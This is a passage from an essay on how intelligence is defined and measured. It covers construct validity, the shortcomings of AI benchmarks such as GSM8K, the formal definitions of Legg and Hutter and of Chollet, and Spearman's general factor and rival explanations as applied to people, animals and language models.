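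This approach also deals with Bridgman's worry that each way of measuring defines a separate concept. Physicists use one concept of temperature for the sun and for a gas in a laboratory because one theory covers both, even though no single instrument can measure both. A good enough theory of intelligence could likewise connect a rat's performance in a maze with a chatbot's score on an exam. Nobody has such a theory, and Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, so applying the idea to rats or chatbots goes beyond their definition.

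A researcher using GSM8K might predict that a model that reasons well will do equally well on the same problems with different names, or on new problems of the same kind. It should also do well on logic puzzles that need several steps. Studies have found evidence against the first two predictions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several in which paraphrases or changed names drastically shifted models' scores on benchmarks. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because models had seen some of the originals in training.

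These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, but they show how a network can provide evidence against a test. They do not establish what went wrong. GSM8K may partly measure memory, or wording may disturb a language model's reasoning more easily than a child's. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that scientists have some freedom over which part of a network to revise, so a defender of GSM8K could keep the benchmark and change the theory of reasoning, at least until the predictions had failed many times.

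Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offered a more definite procedure. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree closely, which is convergent validity. Measures of different traits should agree less, even if they use the same method, which is discriminant validity. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, says this gave researchers a practical methodology, which the network had not.

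Suppose a researcher tests fifty models on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, and scores each skill both by exact match with an answer key and by human marking of written explanations. If GSM8K's exact-match scores measure reasoning, they should correlate highly with the human marks for reasoning. If that correlation is only 0.4, while the exact-match scores for reasoning and reading correlate at 0.8, the benchmark is probably measuring how well models read a question or produce an answer in the required form. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

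The second half of Campbell and Fiske's requirement is hard to meet with language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from scores mostly recovered model size. Close agreement between two benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that they measure the same ability than it would be for tests given to people.

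Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They consider correlations irrelevant. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, and it was valid before anybody could prove it. If the attribute does not exist, no device can measure it, as McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*. If Neisser was right that intelligence is only a resemblance to an ideal person, an intelligence test may still predict things, but there is no quality inside the person for it to measure.

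On this view, GSM8K measures reasoning only if differences in reasoning cause the differences in models' scores. Larger models may both reason better and remember more of their training data, so their scores could correlate strongly with their reasoning even if every correct answer came from memory. Campbell and Fiske's table might not reveal this problem, but Borsboom and colleagues would call the test invalid. The same problems could be a valid test for children, who have to work them out, but not for a model that had memorised them.

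Borsboom and colleagues ask the right question about animals and machines, because correlations found in humans may have different causes elsewhere. But they define validity without giving researchers a way to establish it. Establishing it takes experiments that change how a system could arrive at its answers, along with the evidence the earlier psychologists wanted. Most human testing does not meet even the older standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

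### What AI benchmark articles report

Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers design AI benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove articles that did not test what models could do or did not present a benchmark, which left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

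Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5 per cent of the articles. About 78 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested. Test questions are a sample of all the questions that could be asked, but only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 27 per cent relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

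Only 16 per cent of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model that leads by two points is better or scored higher by chance. About 35 per cent compared their benchmark with others aimed at something similar, the minimum that Campbell and Fiske's method would require.

| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
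|---|---|
| Defined what it measured | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figure of 53.4 per cent for evidence of validity is probably too high, because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured what users wanted. Some judgements were also hard to make. When two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. Its low figure for statistical testing is more reliable than its figures for definitions, because checking for an error bar is easier than deciding whether a concept is contested.

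Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the target, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, study the mistakes models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures its target. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Where there is no agreed definition, they suggest that makers at least state what does not count, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

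## Formal definitions that do not mention humans

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence first and derive a test from the definition. A purely mathematical definition that does not refer to people might put a child, a crow and a chess engine on the same scale. The best-known attempt came from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

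### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because an examiner can't explain a goal to a dog, or to a machine without language, but can reward behaviour that leads towards the goal.

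One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think practically any game, puzzle or exam fits this format.

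An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in each environment, added up over all environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A program, an animal or a person pressing buttons can all be agents.
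- μ is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaging over chance events such as coin tosses.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Σ is an instruction to add up the results for every environment in a set called E. This contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

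By capping total reward, Legg and Hutter avoid having to decide how much less a distant reward counts than an immediate one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and they did not want the definition to depend on a number that somebody had to pick.

The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average. Intelligence tests also rely on Occam's razor. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

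The formula ranks simple programs sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, as any specialised chess engine must. A very basic learning program, which only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, would score higher than Deep Blue because it can pick up some pattern in a great many environments. A program that also remembers its last two moves scores higher still, as does one that can give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn.

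Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI. At every step it considers all the environments that fit what has happened so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but they suspected that people might not score very far above some learning programs, because human brains are so specialised for handling human senses.

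### Why nobody can calculate the score

To be sure that a description of an environment is the shortest, someone would have to run every shorter program and see what it produced. Some of those programs would never stop, and there is no general method for telling which ones. A researcher can therefore find a short description but usually can't rule out a shorter one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a computer can get ever closer to the right value, but no one can tell how close it is.

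Legg and Hutter did not think this was a fault in a definition. They compared it to randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Statisticians run many checks and accept that a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have built a regular sequence that counted as random. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test has this weakness, so the comparison is a good reason to keep definitions separate from tests.

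The comparison fails in one respect, though, because the ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language, while the randomness of an infinite sequence does not.

### How the ranking depends on the language

Suppose there are only two environments. Environment 1 rewards an agent for repeating its last move, and its shortest description is 2 bits long. Environment 2 rewards an agent for changing its move every time, and its shortest description is 5 bits long. Their weights are 2^(−2), or 0.25, and 2^(−5), or about 0.031. Agent X always repeats, so it earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Agent Y always alternates, so it earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. X scores 0.25 and Y scores about 0.031, so X is about eight times as intelligent as Y by this measure.

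Rewriting the descriptions in a programming language that has a very short command for "alternate" and none for "repeat" swaps their lengths. Y then counts as eight times as intelligent as X, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians had long known that the length of a description depends on the language, but this rarely matters. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is included, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. A hundred extra bits make little difference when describing a string of a billion bits, but in the formula for universal intelligence they would divide an environment's weight by 2^100.

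Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of language could alter the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the languages were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the effect has no limit unless the choice of language is restricted. In one of their examples, one first move brings the highest possible reward from then on, and the other brings nothing. A language can be chosen that makes this environment so easy to describe that it receives 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent then scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first move.

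The language used to build AIXI determines its first move, so an examiner can choose a second language in which that move is wrong. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, then scores almost nothing. For any program, even one that does nothing, there is also a language in which it scores almost as high as any agent could. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", whereas the 2007 article had listed objectivity among the measure's virtues.

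The choice of programming language matters less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor guesses the next item in a sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the predictor sees the right answer each time and the evidence eventually outweighs a bad start. An agent that has to act learns only about the actions it tries. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose language leads it to expect no further reward if it ever departs from a fixed routine. It keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields some reward, so it never finds out that this expectation is wrong.

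Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these results unnatural, and an examiner would not choose one by accident. All the languages a sensible person would use may rank capable agents in much the same way, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for deciding which languages are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they could imitate one another, and proved that this method gives no answer. Another idea is to allow only languages that have a short translator into some standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard.

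*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. One reason to doubt this use of the razor is that it is a guide to what an agent should expect when it knows little, whereas Legg and Hutter also use it to decide how much each environment counts. An examiner might reasonably care more about a few complicated environments, such as hospitals, than about many trivial games.

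### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, proving that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

Prediction is a simpler example. Suppose a learner has seen the binary digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. If all strings of seven digits are equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a learner that continues the pattern will be right half the time, and so will a learner that always bets against patterns. The same is true whatever digits came before, so neither learner has an advantage over all possible strings.

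The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is better than others whatever the world is like, but not one that is better at nearly everything in a world with regularities, such as dropped objects falling. Legg and Hutter replied to critics that the theorems do not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. That is correct, but the measure is then only as good as its weights, and Leike and Hutter found the choice of weights to be arbitrary.

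### From theory to a test

The first step towards a usable test came before universal intelligence. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and a colleague designed the C-test, a set of letter puzzles very similar to those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one sequence going forwards and another going backwards. To make the complexity computable, they used a variant that counts a program's running time as well as its length. People's results looked reasonable, but other researchers later found that relatively simple programs could do well on IQ tests. Legg and Hutter also objected that the C-test only requires watching and predicting, whereas success in the world requires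 action.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner could stop at any moment and still have a score. The score would become more accurate the longer the test ran. The subject would act in a finite sample of environments rather than the infinite set, and the difficulty would adjust to suit the subject. Every environment had to be balanced, so that a subject acting at random would have an expected total reward of zero, and none could contain a trap that determined all later rewards.

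Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried out a simplified version. The subject moves around a network of three to nine cells. Two other figures, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed pattern of moves, with Good leaving positive rewards behind it and Evil leaving negative ones. The subject is not told which figure is which, and has to learn where the rewards will be. A full test has seven games, with 350 moves in total, and takes a person about 20 minutes. The researchers gave the figures neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have helped people but not a program.

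Twenty PhD students and staff from a university department took the test, as did Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or at any size of network. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, as the theory predicted.

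Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. The experiment had some obvious flaws: they had tuned the program by trying 400 combinations of settings on this kind of environment, the sample was small, and people could not forget one game before starting the next. But the main lesson they drew was that weights favouring simple environments fill a test with very simple patterns and leave almost no room for learning that builds on earlier learning, or for dealing with others who react. They wanted new weights that would give such situations more importance.

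Carnap's criteria would have allowed a supporter of universal intelligence to accept the result, and Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much above a learning program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had no independent measurement to prove the test wrong. They relied on the ordinary belief that people are more intelligent than a table of numbers, and I think most researchers would have done the same.

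### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought it better to admit the role of people from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he begins by arguing that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence unless we know how the performer got it. Developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. As an extreme case, he describes a program that stores examples and looks up the nearest match. It understands nothing, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game.

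His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The system could also play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. He separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces for each task. In chess, the system would be the training procedure and the skill program would be the finished player. The player has the skill, but only the system can be intelligent. He compares a finished program to a sheet of paper with a proof written on it, since the proof doesn't make the paper intelligent.

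A system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here ω is the value the examiner places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time gets a lower score.

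The fraction is the core of the definition. P, for priors, is the share of the solution already in the system before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system received in training, as a share of the solution. A system that needs the same lesson several times builds up more experience. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system must still supply, given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of shortest programs, which Legg and Hutter used to measure the complexity of environments.

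Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both started with priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.3, its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. If the second needed experience of 0.7, its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.75, so it is half as intelligent on this task. A system with the whole solution built in does not need to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both close to zero.

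Chollet compared the deep learning systems of 2019 to a program that looks up the nearest match, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better. The comparison does not fit the models that have since proved open conjectures, because nobody could have given them the proofs to store. Measuring those models' intelligence with Chollet's definition would still require working out how much of each proof was already in their training data, which included a large part of published mathematics.

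### Why Chollet kept to human tasks

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for every possible agent. Chollet thought this was a mistake, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems. He took their main lesson to be that anything that learns from data must start with assumptions about it. Assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others, so intelligence always has a scope, the range of tasks over which it works. He accepted that the theorems average over all conceivable problems, not just those in our universe, so they don't settle whether human intelligence is universal in practice.

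Chollet argues that human intelligence is not universal by pointing to tasks people do badly. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, are much worse in three, and can hardly do it at all in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. Scores in running, swimming and throwing probably correlate, and someone who does well in all of them is fit in a general sense, but this does not equip them to live on the surface of Venus.

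Chollet concluded that researchers can at present sensibly assess intelligence only within the range of human tasks. He also wanted tests to assume only the knowledge that people are born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he listed four kinds: an understanding of solid, lasting objects, of objects that pursue goals, of small numbers, and of basic geometry. A fair test would avoid words and even arrows, since people have to learn what those mean. On these principles, Chollet built a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which became one of the best-known AI benchmarks.

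Like Carnap, Chollet claimed only that his definition was useful, not that it was the true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, since someone who learned slowly but now gives excellent advice on problems nobody has met before is intelligent by most people's standards.

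### Adaptation and prediction

Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, does not mention people either. It mainly requires a system to cope when it doesn't know enough and has limited time. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition but not intelligent at all by Wang's.

Legg and Hutter objected that a condition about resources is either superfluous, because everything real has limits, or wrong. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, we would not call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This is an objection to measuring intelligence per unit of resources, whereas Wang's condition is about what a system does when resources run out. The condition is not superfluous either, because it excludes a calculator, which handles only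 problems it has a complete method for solving.

By Carnap's criteria, Wang's definition does well on simplicity and on similarity to the everyday concept, because people, crows and companies' trouble-shooters all have to manage with too little time and information. It does less well on exactness, because "adaptation" has to be limited to what an individual learns to meet Colvin's objection about ants and wasps. It does worst on fruitfulness. It has no units, so someone who wanted to know whether a crow or a language model adapts better would first have to invent a way to compare them.

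Chen holds that a definition must not be seriously deficient in any of Carnap's criteria. Chen's proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen added the second part because prediction alone does not explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. This addition also brings the definition closer to the everyday concept of intelligence. For example, a weather model predicts rain better than any farmer, but only the farmer benefits from the forecast, by using it to decide when to bring in the hay.

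The first part is fairly exact, and researchers can test people and machines on it in the same way. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to do this with text. The better someone predicts each letter, the less information they need to reconstruct a passage, so the amount needed measures how well they predict. In 2007 people needed about 1 bit per letter and the best programs about 1.5. But Legg and Hutter point out that a young child would do badly on an encyclopedia despite knowing a good deal about how to get on in the world, so a prediction score depends on the material the examiner chooses.

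The second part is less exact. A farmer benefits from dry hay, and a crow from meat, but it is not clear what benefits a language model. Chen's complaint about the word "memory" seems to apply to "benefit" too. An examiner could decide what counts as a benefit for each machine, much as Legg and Hutter's environments give rewards, but the score would then depend on that decision. Having two parts also makes the proposal a little less simple than prediction alone. Chen ranks it above the five other kinds of definition for fruitfulness, but it is too recent for anyone to have found many laws with it.

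### The cost of leaving people out

The less a definition relies on humans, the harder it seems to be to apply. Legg and Hutter's formula relies on them least, but nobody can calculate it, and researchers don't agree on the language to write it in. Those who tried to turn it into a test ended up checking the result against their opinion of people. Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate, because it also depends on shortest programs. But he had fixed the tasks and the starting knowledge by reference to people, so he could write puzzles that both people and machines can attempt, and compare their results.

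Chollet himself mentions the octopus, which changes its skin to match its surroundings. This skill is complex and highly adaptable, but people don't think of it as intelligent because they do nothing similar. A test limited to human tasks would give the octopus no credit for it. Legg and Hutter's definition would give it credit, but nobody could work out how much.

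## Correlations among test scores and the case for one general ability

Researchers can also look for intelligence without defining it first. If one ability underlies many skills, people who do well on one mental test should tend to do well on others, and researchers can check this against test scores.

Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, tested whether children with sharper senses were also more intelligent, a year before Binet published his intelligence scale. He started with the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. He measured how small a difference each child could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey and two weights. People who knew the children then ranked them for cleverness at school and for common sense outside it. The nine correlations between the senses and intelligence were all positive and averaged 0.38.

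Spearman got clearer results from boys at a preparatory school that trained pupils for Harrow. He had their age-adjusted ranks in four examination subjects, their ranks in music, and their results on a test of how well they could distinguish two notes.

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
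| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists now call the positive manifold. They also nearly always shrink towards the right and the bottom of the table. Spearman called this order a hierarchy and thought one common ability could explain it. Suppose such an ability affects all six subjects, some more strongly than others. The correlation between any two subjects is then the product of their loadings, which is what psychologists call the strength of the ability's effect on each subject. With loadings of 0.98 for Classics, 0.85 for French, 0.79 for English, 0.71 for maths, 0.67 for pitch and 0.64 for music, French and English should correlate at 0.85 × 0.79, or 0.67, as they did. These six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.08.

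Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman also worked out a correction for it. He tried it on a man and a woman shooting at the same numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the corrected figure was 1.00, which was right because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to the children, what the senses had in common also correlated at 1.00 with what the measures of intelligence had in common. He concluded that one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" accounted for the correlations between any two dissimilar mental activities. He added that this law needed far more evidence, and his samples were indeed small, with 24 children in one school and 33 in the other.

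The positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, has held up much better than the claim of a perfect correlation between the senses and intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that scores on a wide range of human mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that psychologists have found the pattern in many cultures.

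### Extracting a general factor

The general factor, or g, is a single number for each person that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. One way to find it is principal component analysis. Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out the scores are), which means the three variances add up to 3.

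A component is a weighted sum of a person's three scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the one with the largest possible variance. The tests are interchangeable here, so they get equal weights of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The variance of the sum is then

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2

The three 1s in the correlation matrix are the variances of the tests, and each of the three correlations counts twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds, and the other two components account for half a unit each.

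The share of variance that the first principal component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. Even with three unrelated tests, the first component would explain a third of the variance. If all the tests correlated at 0.5, it would explain 67 per cent with three tests but 54 per cent with twelve.

The general factor's share of the variance also depends on the method used. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, models only the correlations among tests and sets aside the variance specific to each test. In the example with three tests, each test has a loading of about 0.71, because the product of any two loadings must equal the correlation of 0.5, and the general factor accounts for half of the variance instead of two thirds. In people, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

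When all the correlations among test scores are positive, the first principal component has a positive weight on every test. Researchers will therefore find a general factor in such data, whatever produced the correlations.

### The same numbers without a general ability

In 1916 the British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. For example, the mind might have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the total. Two tests will share about 250 abilities, because the second test will use about half of those the first uses. The correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is about 250/500, or 0.5.

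Three such tests would give the same correlations as the example above, and their first component would account for two thirds of the variance. Thomson's explanation also produces the hierarchy. If tests draw on different shares of the abilities, the correlation between any two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. A Classics examination that used 96 per cent of the abilities and a music test that used 41 per cent would correlate at 0.63, as Classics and music did in Spearman's school.

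Two more recent theories also do without a single general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one of them, mutualism, in 2006. It holds that abilities help one another grow as a child develops. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches the child new words. In a much simplified example, suppose vocabulary and reasoning start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and each then gains 27 per cent of the other's starting level. The two will then correlate at about 0.5.

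Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016, in which tests correlate because they require some of the same mental processes. A word test and a shape test require different specialised skills, but someone who cannot keep their attention on a problem will do badly on both. In Thomson's theory the overlaps were random, but in this one they come mostly from a limited set of processes for controlling attention.

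### A summary or a cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical factor, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would cause the correlations. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman believed in psychological g and connected it with "mental energy". Others have proposed brain speed or efficiency instead. Supporters of Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap all accept psychometric g, but they regard it as a summary, much as a stock market index summarises share prices without moving them.

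The best-known evidence for g does not settle whether it is one general ability or many small ones. Krakauer cites research in which independently built sets of tests gave g factors that correlated at more than 0.95. Many small abilities could also produce close agreement between sets. Suppose that two sets of twelve tests have nothing in common except that every test correlates at 0.5 with every other. Even simple total scores on the two sets will correlate at 0.92, whether a general ability or Thomson's thousand small ones produced the 0.5. On Thomson's account, the totals agree because each set samples nearly all the abilities that the other does.

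Whether g causes test scores matters little to someone who only wants to predict how people will do at school or at work, since g can help with that either way. It does matter if, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, a test can measure only what causes its scores. If Thomson was right, an IQ score reflects how many of a large number of abilities someone has.

Correlations alone cannot show whether test scores depend on a single general ability or on Thomson's many small ones. To find out, researchers would have to change an ability and see which test scores change. Improving a single general ability should raise scores on all tests, especially those with the highest loadings. Improving a few of Thomson's small abilities should raise scores only on the tests that use them.

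### Mice, dogs and honeybees

Biologists can look for a positive manifold in animals because it does not depend on language or schooling. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks that made different demands on their senses and movements. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. A single factor would account for 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. If all the correlations were equal, 38 per cent would put each at only about 0.22, roughly half the average that psychologists find in people, although the share of variance is close to the human figure.

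Ilić and Gignac also list orangutans, dogs and deer among the species in which researchers have found a general factor. In a 2017 review of the animal research, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik considered the results from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but argued that researchers still had to validate the factor before interpreting it that way.

A hungry mouse may work harder at any task with a food reward, and a timid one may do badly in any unfamiliar box. Either would produce positive correlations without any difference in intelligence, so researchers can check whether the general factor remains when they vary the reward or adjust for boldness. Spearman had a similar worry about effort. He once had to test boys' sight and sense of weight at a few hours' notice, with no masters in the room after the first few minutes, and some boys tried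 hard while others were visibly indifferent. The correlations with intelligence fell to 0.13 and 0.12, so he concluded that zeal did not explain the link between the senses and intelligence in his other experiments.

The dispute now extends to insects. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) argue that their findings contradict theories in which specialised mental modules evolved first, including a proposal that small brains have no room for the structures behind general ability. If Thomson's account is right, a positive manifold needs no special structure, so small brains could still produce one.

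Even if honeybees have a general factor, it would not put them on the same scale as people, because the factor describes differences among the individuals in a sample. Knowing that a bee scored far above the average bee, and a person far below the average person, would not show which was more intelligent.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they identified as language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, and concluded that the models did not have one undivided ability. But 29 models is a very small sample for this kind of analysis, and the tasks still correlated with one another at 0.56 on average.

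Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Larger samples gave very similar results. They expected the 12 tests to fall into four groups: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The data did not support all four. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

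That general factor is stronger than the one usually found in humans. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training. Chollet draws a similar distinction between intelligence and skill. Gignac and Szodorai had already proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold among AI systems, even if those systems perform poorly.

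The tests included in an analysis also affect how general the factor looks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They also gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the standard test of how people reason about unfamiliar problems, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on those 10 benchmarks plus one other.

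Ten models are too few to give a reliable correlation, and the models may have had trouble seeing the pictures, not reasoning about them. Even so, a researcher who chose ten picture puzzles instead of ten popular benchmarks might have found a different general factor. Spearman's data had a similar limitation, because the school he studied had no examination in carpentry or football.

### Why models are not like a human population

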